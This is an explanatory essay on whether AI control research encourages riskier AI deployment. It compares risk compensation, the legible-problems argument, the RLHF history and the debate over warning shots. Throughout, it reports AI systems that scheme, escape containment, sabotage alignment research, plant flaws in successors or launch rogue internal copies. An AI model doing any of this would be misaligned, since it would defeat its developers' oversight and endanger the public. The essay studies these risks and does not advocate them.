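# Does AI control research speed up risky AI deployment? The evidence on risk compensation

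## What risk compensation is and how AI control could cause it

Risk compensation is the tendency of people to take more risk with something because it has become safer. Drivers with better brakes may follow the car in front more closely, and people who put on sunscreen may stay longer in the sun. It is also called the Peltzman effect, after the economist Sam Peltzman, whose 1975 study of American car-safety standards made the idea famous, although later work showed his results were wrong. AI control is a branch of safety research that develops safeguards meant to prevent disaster even if an AI system is deliberately working against its developers. Some critics suspect that these safeguards also lead to risk compensation, because a company that has them may deploy a system it does not trust, publicly or internally, sooner and more widely than it otherwise would. If that happens, overall risk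 rises only if the extra use adds more risk than the safeguards remove.

Risk compensation has become a practical question in late 2026 because developers have begun to hold back their strongest systems. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI paused its frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped the closed environment meant to hold it. On 23 October the company announced that it had resumed training and internal use of its most advanced models, after tightening security and barring internet access during training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. A month later, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources to report that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest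 models could be safely released. Some of the debate was about keeping such models for internal use only. A company that is holding back a valuable model for safety reasons could decide to use it once better safeguards are available.

### Degrees of compensation, and effects that resemble it

*People interact closer when a face mask is worn*, a 2023 study of behaviour during the COVID-19 pandemic, defines risk compensation as a case in which one behaviour lowers the actual probability of harm and causes another behaviour that raises it. Companies use more AI every year for reasons unrelated to safeguards, so only the growth that a safeguard causes counts as compensation. Identifying it requires comparing AI use with what it would have been without the safeguard.

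Suppose an activity causes 100 accidents a year, and a new safeguard would cut that to 40 if people's behavior stayed the same. If people respond by taking more risk and the count settles at 70, compensation is partial. At 100 it is full, and the safeguard has achieved nothing. At 120 it is more than full, and the safeguard has done net harm. Evidence that people take more risk does not by itself show which of these has occurred. *Risk compensation and face mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Yan, Bayham and colleagues, 2021) found that Americans under mask orders spent 11 to 24 fewer minutes a day at home and went to restaurants more often, but could not determine whether transmission had risen or fallen.

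Risk compensation is a much weaker claim than risk homeostasis, the theory that people have a fixed appetite for risk and adjust their behavior until perceived danger returns to the level they prefer. It also differs from disinhibition, which *Give PrEP a chance*, a 2019 commentary on HIV prevention, describes as a loss of self-restraint, as when a drunk person stops caring about danger. If a company ignores a hazard because it is desperate to win a race, its behavior is closer to disinhibition than to risk compensation, since no safeguard caused the change.

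Crowding out can also be mistaken for risk compensation. If outside researchers give a company a safeguard and the company responds by cutting its own safety staff, total protection rises by less than the researchers hoped, even if the company deploys the same systems in the same way.

Control research can also make AI more capable directly, without anyone becoming more relaxed about risk. In the discussion beneath *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025), an essay by the AI safety researcher Wentworth, one commenter objected that developers would use methods for getting useful research out of AI systems to speed up work on superintelligence as much as work on alignment. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety group Redwood Research, replied that the objection applies to any measure that gives developers more options early on, but added that this did not make the objection wrong. Ryan Greenblatt,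 also of Redwood, thought that work on systems plotting against their developers would advance superintelligence research only to the extent that those systems would have sabotaged that research. That effect could be large, because if sabotage were the main thing keeping a system from being useful, a safeguard against sabotage would make the system more useful at once.

### AI control and untrusted systems

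Redwood Research's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* presents control as a response to scheming, in which an AI system hides its real aims and chooses the actions most likely to let it eventually seize power. The group wants developers to adopt measures that would prevent unacceptable outcomes even from a scheming system. In *AI Control and Why AI Security People Should Care* (2025), Shlegeris compares the problem to insider threats in computer security, where the possible attacker already works inside the organisation.

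Alignment research tries to make an AI system pursue what its developers intend, so that nobody needs to restrain it. Control research tries to limit the damage a system could do, without changing its aims. Control researchers call a system "untrusted" when its developers cannot rule out that it is working against them, even if it is in fact harmless. Companies now pursue both approaches together, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) lists alignment, containment and monitoring as separate layers of protection.

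This difference explains why critics worry about control in particular. Solving alignment would remove much of the danger in using AI more, whereas a successful control measure leaves a possibly hostile system in place and gives its developer a reason to keep using it. Control researchers acknowledge this. Shlegeris defends the work as improving the tradeoff between safety and usefulness, and he considers getting useful research out of scheming systems part of the field's job. Some extra use is therefore intended, and the dispute is over how much will follow and what harm it might do.

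### The chain from safeguard to added risk

Control research raises total risk through compensation only if several things happen in turn. First, the research lowers the risk that company leaders perceive. A developer that was holding back then deploys sooner, more widely or with more autonomy for the system, and rivals may speed up in response. Finally, the increase in exposure, meaning the amount of risky activity, outweighs the gain in safety per use.

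Perceived risk matters more here than actual risk, since leaders act on what they believe. Researchers can look for this link in companies' own rules and safety documents. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Under a rule like that, a safeguard good enough to support the documentation also allows the company to proceed. Safety work then leads to more activity through the procedure itself, even if nobody feels safer. Wei Dai makes a broader argument from the same connection in *Legible vs illegible AI safety problems* (2025), that solving the problems leaders can recognise brings deployment forward and leaves less time for the ones they can't.

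Whether developers were holding back at all is perhaps the most disputed link. Risk compensation requires a binding safety constraint, meaning a concern that keeps a developer from deploying something it would otherwise deploy. Without one, a new safeguard can only help, because the developer was already going as fast as it could. Alan Chan and Sam Manning, two AI researchers whom Gioino interviewed for *We can't trust them completely* (2026), said that companies had often not put internal safeguards in place. Firms that run powerful models without the available safeguards are unlikely to be waiting for better ones. However, the August pause suggests that developers do sometimes hold back, as does Anthropic's statement to Mills that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow for more security. Constraints may bind only at some companies and at some times, which researchers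 could check by examining records of delays and the reasons given at the time.

The step from reassurance to deployment can also be seen in release dates and in the permissions that companies grant their systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on the day the pause became public, describes new safeguards as guiding the pace of model development. The October restart fits that description, but the safeguards may not have caused it. Commercial pressure might have ended the pause anyway, perhaps with weaker protection.

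Competition between developers can amplify risk compensation. Even a developer with no competitors could take on enough extra risk to outweigh the safety gained from control, but if one company's faster release pushes others to hurry, AI use will grow more across the industry than at that company alone. Formal models can show how this happens, but direct evidence is scarce because AI companies have many reasons to race.

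The last link, the balance between added exposure and safety per use, is the hardest to observe. Road deaths are frequent enough that researchers can compare them before and after a new law. An AI catastrophe would be rare and possibly irreversible, so researchers have to estimate the added exposure and the safety per use separately, then weigh one against the other.

### Break-even growth

Let *e* be the fraction by which a safeguard cuts the hazard of each unit of use, and let *m* be the factor by which use grows because of it. Total risk is hazard per unit multiplied by units of use, so the safeguard multiplies total risk by

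(1 − *e*) × *m*.

Risk stays the same when this product equals 1, so the break-even growth factor is *m* = 1/(1 − *e*). A safeguard that removes 60% of the hazard (*e* = 0.6) breaks even when use grows to 2.5 times its former level. If use grows by a factor of 1.5, risk falls by 40%, because 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6. If use triples, risk rises by 20%. The stronger the safeguard, the more use must grow to cancel its benefit. At *e* = 0.9 use must grow tenfold, while at *e* = 0.1 growth of about 11% is enough.

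Medical researchers make the same calculation. In *Cost-Effectiveness of Male Circumcision for HIV Prevention in a South African Setting*, Kahn, Marseille and Auvert (2006) used a trial in which circumcision reduced men's risk of acquiring HIV by 60%. Circumcised men in the trial had 18% more sexual contacts than the other men. For a wider programme, Kahn and colleagues assumed a 25% rise in risky behaviour, which would reduce the net protection to 50%. They calculated that risky behaviour would have to rise by 150%, the same factor of 2.5, to cancel the benefit. If circumcision reduced the risk by only 34%, the bottom of the plausible range, a 52% rise would be enough.

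For AI, the calculation needs another factor, because a developer with better safeguards may move on to a more dangerous system as well as run more copies of the same one. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, describes a more dangerous system arriving together with stronger safeguards. Astra was the first model that the company rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance, and the rating required stronger safeguards. If *d* is how dangerous the new systems are per unit of use, relative to the old ones and before any safeguard, total risk is multiplied by (1 − *e*) × *m* × *d*. The table shows the results for *e* = 0.6.

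| Growth in use (*m*) | Relative danger (*d*) | Risk compared with before | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 60% lower | none |
| 1.5 | 1 | 40% lower | partial |
| 2.5 | 1 | unchanged | full |
| 3 | 1 | 20% higher | more than full |
| 1.5 | 2 | 20% higher | more than full |

Modest growth is harmless in the second row and harmful in the last only because the kind of system deployed is different. Counting users or working hours would not reveal this difference. The safeguard may also work less well on the stronger system. Wentworth argues that control research is meant only for early transformative AI, while Shlegeris thinks the methods would probably still reduce risk from moderately superhuman systems. If *e* fell from 0.6 to 0.3 in the last row, risk would rise to 0.7 × 1.5 × 2 = 2.1 times its old level.

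Developers also respond to what they believe *e* is. A company that thinks a safeguard removes 90% of the hazard could expand use fivefold and expect to halve its risk. If the safeguard actually removed only 60%, the company's risk would double.

The formula treats risk as proportional to use, which is a fair approximation only while the chance of disaster is small. If one deployment had a 50% chance of disaster, a safeguard with *e* = 0.6 would lower that to 20%. Three such deployments, failing independently, would have about a 49% chance of at least one disaster, but the formula gives 60%. Copies of the same model also share its flaws and may fail together, so doubling the number of copies might not double the chance of a failure, though it could make a failure worse.

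The result also depends on whose risk is counted. Kalichman, Eaton and Pinkerton (2007), in *Circumcision for HIV Prevention*, objected that Kahn and colleagues had counted the added danger to circumcised men but left out the danger that infected men who took more risks would pose to their partners. A 2008 simulation study, *Understanding the Impact of Male Circumcision Interventions on the Spread of HIV*, found that if circumcised men became about 60% less likely to use condoms with casual partners, infections among women could rise even while infections in the whole population fell by about 16%. Economists call harm to people who had no part in the decision an externality. An AI company collects most of the revenue from a deployment and would bear only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe, so growth in deployment that looks worthwhile to the company can leave everyone else clearly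 worse off.

### What kinds of evidence exist

Formal models come closest to the subject in one respect, because they model AI developers. They can show when a company that weighs benefits against danger would compensate partially, fully or more than fully. Which of these it would do depends on quantities nobody has measured, such as how much the company fears a catastrophe compared with going without the technology.

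Randomised trials and laboratory experiments are the best way to show that protection itself changed behaviour. But their subjects are mostly individuals making decisions about their own bodies, often over short periods, and the trial itself can weaken the effect being studied. Kalichman and colleagues point out that men in the circumcision trials received continuing counselling and free condoms, which an ordinary programme might not supply. Studies of new laws and health programmes avoid this problem and cover whole populations, but they control less well for everything else that changed at the time. In both kinds of study, most of the people are not competing with a rival.

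A company competing to release the best AI model is more like a racing driver than an ordinary driver, because going slightly faster may let it win. But racing drivers risk being hurt in their own crashes, whereas most of the harm an AI company causes can fall on other people.

The most direct evidence comes from the companies' safety policies, release dates and pauses, and from employees' accounts, many of them anonymous. This evidence is also the hardest to interpret, because there are few companies, they change many things at once, and no one can observe what OpenAI would have done in October 2026 without its new safeguards.

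## The argument that solving visible safety problems speeds up deployment

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI risk for many years, set out the most general version of this argument in November 2025. He had felt bad on hearing that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic to work on alignment, even though he had often said he wanted more philosophers in the field. He concluded that he wanted people working on different problems. *Legible vs illegible AI safety problems* calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can recognise it. Illegible problems are obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so these leaders and policymakers may well go ahead with deployment without a solution to them. Dai accepts that the difference is one of degree.

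### Dai's premises

1. Leaders are unlikely to deploy an AI system, or let others deploy it, while a safety problem they can see appears unsolved.
2. Solving such a problem therefore brings deployment forward.
3. Earlier deployment leaves less time for the problems leaders cannot see, and they will not wait for those.

If all three premises hold, work on highly visible problems has little value and may do harm, much as work on making AI more capable would. The word "appears" in the first premise matters because leaders act on what they believe, so if they mistakenly thought a problem was solved, they would deploy sooner, just as they would after a real solution.

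Suppose leaders will not deploy an AI system until they have a way to control it, and control researchers will find one in year 6. Other researchers will solve a second problem, which leaders don't know about, in year 5. Deployment comes in year 6, with both problems solved. If extra funding lets the control researchers finish in year 4, deployment moves to year 4, when the hidden problem is still unsolved. Finishing control early has this effect only if control is the last visible obstacle. If leaders were also waiting for a defence against misuse that would arrive in year 6, the deployment date would not change.

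At first Dai gave no examples, because most readers would dismiss an illegible problem as unreal. When a commenter pressed him, he gave examples of legible problems, such as an AI system that expresses a desire for human extinction or helps terrorists build biological weapons. A few days later, his *Problems I've tried to legibilize* listed possible illegible problems, including the human tendency to neglect risks while trying to do good and the chance that the economy after human-level AI will concentrate power in few hands.

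Dai advises making hidden problems visible to leaders, which he thinks is almost as good as solving them because leaders would then delay deployment. His argument also implies that work on a problem can go from helpful to harmful once leaders recognise the problem. A researcher who persuades them that a problem is real should therefore consider moving to another, if other hidden problems remain. Dai criticises the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has turned from research to public outreach, for concentrating on takeover by misaligned AI. If someone announced a breakthrough in alignment, he writes, the public would see no remaining reason to hold back.

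One commenter traced much of the same logic to a 2023 talk by Shlegeris. As the commenter understood him, Shlegeris looks for problems that companies neglect now but will care about by the time they deploy AI powerful enough to transform society. If Dai's premises are right, this is a bad way to choose problems, because a ready solution removes the delay the problem would have caused once leaders noticed it. But if leaders would have deployed anyway, the ready solution may be the only protection the system gets.

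Wentworth, whose essay against control research came out ten months before Dai's, was suspicious of the argument's form. In the comments on *Legible vs illegible AI safety problems*, he described a pattern in which people oppose a plainly good change because they expect others to respond to it badly. He wrote that the standard reply is "good things are good", though he did not fully endorse it. Dai answered that the usual case against capabilities research has the same form, since a more capable system does harm only if somebody deploys it too early or fails to secure it. Wentworth thought the cases differed because capabilities research directly builds the dangerous thing.

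Dai is right that the form of an argument does not refute it. Every claim of risk compensation has this form, and some are true. But the comparison with capabilities research omits that a safeguard makes each use less dangerous, which capabilities research does not do. Faster deployment would have to add enough risk to outweigh that benefit. If the argument is wrong, believing it would also do harm. After reading Dai's post, one reader reported caring slightly less about keeping AI from helping with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

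### Why control is a plausible case

Executives can easily understand the danger of an AI system that sabotages the company's code or tries to escape, and such a system also does poor work. In the discussion beneath *The Case Against AI Control Research*, one commenter imagined early human-level systems whose scheming very obviously prevents their use in research. A method for getting useful research out of them would then strengthen the economic incentive to build smarter ones.

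Scheming can be hard to see, though, because a system that schemes well looks trustworthy. Leaders who see no misbehaviour have no reason to delay deployment. Control research then guards against a danger they would have overlooked, so by Dai's reasoning it is worth doing. Scheming delays deployment only once staff have caught systems misbehaving or have come to expect it. The escape behind OpenAI's August pause was a very visible example. The same monitoring method could therefore be clearly useful one year and open to Dai's objection a few years later.

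Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, has a related worry that preventing small failures makes large ones more likely. He is concerned about the warnings people receive, not the date of deployment, which is Dai's concern.

### Faster research on both sides

Control could also shorten the time to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. The commenter who objected to Shlegeris was worried about this, since developers could use controlled AI to build superintelligence as easily as to work on alignment. Suppose that human researchers would need 20 years to align a superintelligence and 10 years to build one. If controlled AI made both kinds of research ten times faster, alignment would take two years and building would take one, so superintelligence would still arrive first because both had sped up equally.

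Control might not help safety and capabilities research equally. Another commenter on *The Case Against AI Control Research* suggested that scheming systems would, by default, hold back more on safety research. In the example, if sabotage limited the speed-up to twofold for alignment but left it at eightfold for capabilities, alignment would take ten years and superintelligence fifteen months. Stopping the sabotage would shrink the gap from almost nine years to one. Superintelligence would still arrive first, but a one-year pause would be enough to change that.

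Nobody knows whether scheming systems would behave this way. An early system might have as much reason as people do to avoid a successor with different aims, and might sabotage capabilities research to prevent one. But capabilities research has clearer measures of success, so sabotage there would be easier to notice.

Shlegeris replied that the objection would count against anything that widens developers' options in this period. His point is mainly about consistency, since someone who rejects control because developers may misuse the extra research should also reject most other ways of making early AI useful for alignment. Some critics would accept that conclusion. One wrote that they would feel better about control if its advocates were also trying to get a pause on superintelligence. Control researchers answered in the comments on *The Case Against AI Control Research* that they had never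 offered control as a complete plan. Redwood Research advises companies to be very wary of building wildly superintelligent systems and expects that control alone could not make such systems safe.

Wentworth's main argument in *The Case Against AI Control Research* does not depend on anyone speeding up deployment. He argues that scheming by early human-level systems accounts for only a small part of the total risk. He thinks most of the danger comes from later, stronger AI, after early systems have produced alignment research that looks right but is wrong, which he calls "slop". A company could control an early system perfectly and still act on a false solution, because the system can be wrong without lying and its answers are hard to check. Shlegeris replied that stopping early systems from escaping or sabotaging research seemed robustly good. He did not find the essay a convincing reason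 to give control less than, say, a fifth of all safety research effort. Eight months later, Wentworth noted that neither of them had yet argued the underlying question of how likely early scheming is and how hard it would be to fix.

Wentworth thinks control does little good, while Dai's argument implies that it may do harm. A reader can accept either view without the other, but together they make a stronger case against control than either does alone. Some made-up numbers from a commenter on *The Case Against AI Control Research* help to show why. Suppose the risk from early systems is 10% and the risk from superintelligence, if humanity gets that far, is 99%. The chance of surviving both is 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.9%. If a billion dollars spent on control halves the early risk, the chance rises to 0.95 × 0.01, or 0.95%. If the same sum spent on alignment cuts the later risk to 98%, the chance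 doubles to 1.8%.

The commenter concluded that both were worth funding. However, the calculation assumes that spending on control does not affect the later risk. If it also sped up the arrival of superintelligence and reduced the chance of surviving that stage from 1% to less than about 0.947%, the gain from control would disappear. A relative fall of only about a twentieth is enough to cancel the gain because control addresses a small part of the danger.

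### Nielsen's version

The physicist Michael Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, reaches a similar conclusion through a different argument. He thinks the basic danger of superintelligence is the power it confers, whether people or machines wield it. Superintelligence could help someone discover what he calls a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and easily made technology that could kill most of humanity. He accepts that alignment and control work reduces certain kinds of risk. But he argues that it also makes superintelligence far more commercially viable, and so brings dangerous capabilities closer while the institutions that might contain them lag behind.

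Safeguards at one company also would not bind anyone else. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an openly available model far more helpful for producing pandemic agents.

Nielsen's argument requires only that customers avoid a product that insults them or messes up their files, and buy it once those problems are fixed. It doesn't require leaders to wait deliberately, as Dai's does. Nielsen's argument fits alignment better than control, because a monitor that inspects an AI system's work and sometimes blocks it adds cost and delay, and attracts customers only if sabotage had put them off.

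Nielsen also observes that the market largely supplies technical alignment, because AI companies spend more on it as they grow. That weakens his case against any individual who does the work, since a researcher who refuses will delay companies very little if they will pay for it anyway. His test for choosing work is whether it makes AI companies more central and powerful or builds capacity elsewhere in society, especially in governance and defence. Control research would probably fail that test even when an outside group does it, because AI companies are its main users. Nielsen believes that many people working on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic have made a very bad outcome more likely, though he says he hopes he is wrong.

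### The dispute over human feedback

Both sides argue over the history of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to produce answers that people rate highly. Researchers at OpenAI, some of them motivated by safety, began developing it in 2017, and the company used it in ChatGPT, which it released in late 2022. Earlier chatbots had often been offensive. Nielsen says that RLHF made ChatGPT far more polite, and that the product's success then helped set off a race towards superintelligence. Analysts at UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users two months after its launch.

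Paul Christiano, one of the main developers of RLHF, defended the work soon afterwards in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that researchers cannot productively study harder alignment problems until they have tried the basic solutions and seen how those fail. More ambitious methods, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, build directly on RLHF. Dai anticipates this defence in a footnote to his post. He asks whether it might be safer and more valuable to work on still less visible problems, even if work on a visible problem is a step towards a less visible one.

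Christiano replied to the charge of speeding up AI by arguing that RLHF was not very important to revenue at the time. He said that training a model to imitate good examples worked nearly as well, and that somebody would have developed RLHF anyway. He also thought that slowing progress by keeping AI less useful would partly backfire, because people would underestimate what the systems could do, then catch up abruptly when they noticed. He compared slowing progress this way to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes would stay painful and voters would resist new ones. He offered a "wild guess" that his work from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

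Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the essay appeared, was baffled by this. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he wrote that RLHF was roughly the only difference between ChatGPT and the much less famous GPT-3. He estimated that ChatGPT alone had been worth about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, partly by starting a contest between Google and Microsoft. He doubted that the method was bound to arrive when it did, because the only other laboratory to have built its own RLHF system was Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded.

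Christiano credited ChatGPT's success mostly to its being easy for the public to use, being built for conversation, and reaching people who had not realised how good language models had already become. He thought they would have found out by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. He also expected that John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have done RLHF or something equally good without any push from safety researchers.

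The two came closer to agreeing once they compared definitions. Habryka put total investment in AI, broadly defined, at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, which made his $10 billion a 2% to 5% increase. Christiano was probably happy to accept that, and guessed that the whole ChatGPT release had brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks. Habryka still thought the money would speed up AI progress three to five times as much as ordinary AI investment, because more of it would go directly towards human-level AI. He also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race.

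Microsoft added the chatbot Sydney to its Bing search engine in early 2023, and it soon became notorious for hostile replies. An outside observer guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka judged Sydney commercially unviable and took the comparison with ChatGPT as evidence that RLHF had mattered a great deal. This evidence is weak because it relies on a guess about how Microsoft trained Sydney, and because the two products differed in other ways.

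The episode supports part of what Dai and Nielsen argue. A visible fault stood in the way of a product, researchers with safety motives helped to remove it, and use grew enormously. People still dispute how much of that growth RLHF caused. And if somebody else would have done the work anyway, the researchers caused less of both the harm and the benefit. A commenter said that this made Christiano's contribution neutral at best. Christiano replied that most research matters because it gets something done sooner or in a different way.

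How much a few weeks matter depends on what people would have done with them. Christiano thought little was lost by accelerating AI in 2018, because few people were doing anything to reduce the risk. He also expected most effective safety work to happen once systems came close to being dangerous. If he was right, losing a week in late 2026 matters more than losing one in 2018.

### Would developers otherwise halt?

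Dai's readers doubted his first premise most. A commenter on *Legible vs illegible AI safety problems* called it the halt assumption and noted that in July 2025 the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler. Another commenter expected that competition would push companies to deploy a system even if somebody showed them a 20% chance of catastrophic safety problems. Microsoft's release of Sydney is also evidence against the premise.

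In a 2024 essay, *Would catching your AIs trying to escape convince AI developers to slow down...?*, Shlegeris imagined an extreme case. A company's AI systems do most of its research, and staff catch one of them trying to reach the servers that store it, apparently to launch a copy without safeguards. Shlegeris would want to stop using the system, but he was not confident that the company would, since colleagues could explain away a single incident and warn about falling behind. This suggests that developers will go on using untrusted systems whether or not control measures exist, which is a reason to have those measures in place. It is also a reason to doubt that catching a system trying to escape would be enough to make a developer stop using it.

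In the earlier example, faster research solves control in year 4 instead of year 6, and the hidden problem takes until year 5. If developers deploy as soon as control is solved, the faster research means they deploy a year before the hidden problem is solved instead of a year after.

| What leaders do | Control solved in year 6 | Control solved in year 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for control | Deploy in year 6 with both problems solved | Deploy in year 4 with the hidden problem open |
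| Deploy in year 4 regardless | Deploy with both problems open | Deploy with only the hidden problem open |

Faster control research makes things worse in the first row and better in the second, though the research itself is identical.

Dai responded to the doubt by narrowing his claim. He wrote that if leaders ignore some visible problems, the argument still applies to whichever safety problems are likely to hold up deployment. This keeps the argument valid, but a problem's visibility alone no longer shows whether solving it will speed up deployment. Dai suggested that for xAI the problem most likely to hold up a release was "wokeness". The narrower argument applies to control only where untrustworthy behaviour is a safety problem likely to hold up deployment.

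The pauses and delays of 2026 show that restraint is sometimes possible, at least for a while. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* calls thorough restraint "a live possibility" and argues that even limited or temporary success could make a significant difference. Employees at the leading companies seem less sure that the means to restrain development exist. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz discusses their request for the ability to control its pace.

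Halts also vary in length. A developer might wait a month for better safeguards and then go ahead without them. In that case, control research can remove at most a month of preparation, and it may provide protection for years afterwards. Suppose a safeguard lowers the chance of catastrophe by two percentage points, and each month of delay, spent on other safety problems, would lower it by 0.2 points. The safeguard then does net harm only if it removes more than ten months of delay. OpenAI's pause lasted less than three months. If many more people were working on the hidden problems, so that each month of delay lowered the chance by a full point, the safeguard would do net harm if it removed more than two months.

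The deciding factual disagreement is therefore about how long developers would have kept an untrusted system out of use if control research had not given them a way to use it.

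## The argument that preventing small failures makes large ones likelier

A safeguard could also do harm without speeding up deployment. In March 2025, Jan Kulveit argued in *AI Control May Increase Existential Risk* that control may prevent the moderate accidents that would have pushed governments and the public to act. AI safety researchers call these accidents warning shots. Kulveit described his argument as mostly a guess about how events would go.

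### Lost warnings

Kulveit expects control to matter little if alignment research is going reasonably well. If alignment research is failing, he thinks control makes moderately large warning shots less likely, and both ineffective warnings and a complete AI takeover more likely.

Kulveit argues that society already has many ways of resisting a takeover by any single actor. Overthrowing the Chinese government, for example, would not be easy. He therefore thinks that in most cases where control stops a hostile system, the rest of society would have stopped it anyway, after it had done some visible damage. Control prevents that damage, but people then don't learn from it.

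A company could still publicise the attempts its safeguards stopped. Kulveit doubts that it would, because the full details might threaten the company's survival. He expects it would instead issue vague, reassuring statements that the safeguards had worked as intended. He thinks few people would respond if they could not see how bad the outcome would have been.

In ordinary risk compensation, total risk could rise because whoever has the safeguard takes more risk. Here, it could rise even if the company behaves as it would have without the safeguard, because everyone else fails to take precautions that an accident would have prompted.

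Kulveit worries about safeguards that confine weak AI systems but fail against strong ones. He does not object to every method of confinement, and he thinks those based on formal proof or theory are more likely to keep working as systems grow stronger.

### Greenblatt's replies

Ryan Greenblatt called this a real concern but doubted that it made control harmful overall. He argued that people who look for misbehaviour are more likely to find evidence of it. He would be surprised if the best way to alert the world were to avoid looking, let AI systems succeed at escape or sabotage, and hope that this caused alarm without adding much danger.

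Greenblatt asked Kulveit which events he had in mind. They would have to be events that control prevents, that would provoke a strong response to misalignment, and that pose a small enough risk for the response to be worth it. The clearest example Greenblatt could think of was a fairly weak system that escapes and tries to gain power with almost no chance of success, but does such obvious damage that people react far more strongly than if the company had caught it escaping. He found this unlikely because he thought AI systems would probably not escape and do clear damage until they had a plausible chance of winning.

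Most of the strategies that worry Greenblatt take place inside the company. A system might start an unmonitored copy of itself on the company's computers, which he calls a rogue internal deployment. It might sabotage alignment research or plant hidden flaws in the training of later models. Greenblatt argued that only the company could notice any of this. An escape could become public, but he thought that it too might well go undetected. Some of the control measures he favours are meant to detect misbehaviour after the fact, so they could reveal incidents that would otherwise have stayed unknown.

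Greenblatt also values control for reasons unrelated to warnings. He wrote that continuing alignment research could not fix the situation if a rogue copy gained high-level permissions and a large share of the company's computing power. Control might also help developers catch scheming systems often enough to understand what had gone wrong. He said he would be substantially less excited about control if it produced only evidence.

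### Who learns of an incident

Kulveit replied that it matters who gets the evidence. A safety team that catches a model sabotaging its work knows something the public does not, and he did not expect the company to respond with anything as strong as shutting down. He said that in aviation, governments acted effectively only after people had died, even when the faults were already known, and that until then some companies had fixed the faults and others had not. OpenAI's pause in August 2026 suggests that a company will sometimes act forcefully on its own incidents, although in that case it was responding to a failure of its safeguards, not to a case where they had worked.

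The two men also disagreed about how AI systems would behave. Kulveit thinks secret power-seeking is much harder than open power-seeking, so even quite clever systems would make mistakes, and people would see afterwards what had happened. He expects a smooth range of accidents, from small to catastrophic, and would rather the early ones came from less capable systems. Greenblatt expects almost no public accidents, especially fatal ones, until it is too late. Kulveit cited Microsoft's chatbot Sydney, which had alarmed people outside the companies and attracted supporters who wanted to free it. Greenblatt doubted that Sydney had much effect on society and did not expect more incidents like it.

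Whether control lowers overall risk can depend on how likely a stopped attempt is to prompt a government response, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an AI system makes an attempt that, without control, has a 1% chance of ending in takeover, and that a strong government response would lower the later risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points. If a failed attempt were sure to become public and had a 50% chance of producing that response, it would lower later risk by five points on average. If control stopped the attempt and a bland company statement had a 10% chance of producing the same response, the statement would lower later risk by one point on average. Control would then reduce immediate risk by one point but give up a four-point reduction in later risk.

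If the public would have noticed only one in four such attempts, as Greenblatt's view suggests, the warning would be worth 1.25 points on average. Control would then lose 0.25 points and save 1 point. Neither calculation includes the harm to people from the accident itself.

One commenter thought this last omission was the real problem, and wrote that it seemed "naïvely evil" to knowingly let the world walk into a medium-sized catastrophe. The commenter accepted that preventing a catastrophe could be wrong if it made extinction more likely, but thought there should be a strong presumption against planning around other people's future mistakes, because people who do this can easily fool themselves.

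Kulveit answered with the analogy of a dam that holds back the floods that come every one, five or ten years but may burst in a fifty-year flood. Because people feel safe, they build houses near the river, so the big flood does more damage than it would have without the dam. He added that he was not advising anyone to create warning shots deliberately. The commenter replied that they objected to letting warning shots happen, and that some houses already stood by the river.

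A questioner in the discussion also asked whether Kulveit, who saw accidents as useful, would support a company publishing a highly autonomous AI system for anyone to download, since this would probably cause many accidents. The questioner thought such a release fitted Kulveit's reasoning better than opposing control did, but expected it to kill a great many people.

### The doomed climber

Three philosophers reach a more sweeping conclusion that does not depend on warnings. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, a paper subtitled "A Climb to Armageddon?", imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk cannot prevent the fall, but it will let her climb higher first, so she may die where she would have broken a few bones. A bystander should refuse to give it to her. They then apply the same reasoning to AI:

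1. **Certain Failure.** A safety failure will occur, meaning an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. **Getting Worse.** The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect the world to be.
3. **Comparison.** Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at the first failure.
4. **Common Decency.** If we expect an action to make things worse, we should not take it.

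On this argument, we should not provide AI safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues exempt sterilised surgical instruments and aircraft checklists because these do not obviously help the things they protect become more dangerous.

The argument depends mostly on Getting Worse. Comparison is nearly true by definition while AI is advancing, since a measure that delays failure delays it until systems are stronger. The philosophers define Getting Worse more carefully in a footnote, as the claim that ranking actions by how powerful AI will be at its first failure also ranks them by how badly things will go overall. Anyone who accepts both premises has already accepted that safety measures make things worse. Certain Failure makes Getting Worse believable because it rules out a safety measure preventing the failure altogether.

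Suppose an early failure would do 1 unit of harm and a later one 10. If failure is certain, a measure that delays it raises the expected harm from 1 to 10. If the measure also cuts the chance of failure to 5%, the expected harm is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, and the measure is worth having. But if the later failure would do 1,000 units of harm, its chance would have to be below 0.1% for the measure to reduce expected harm.

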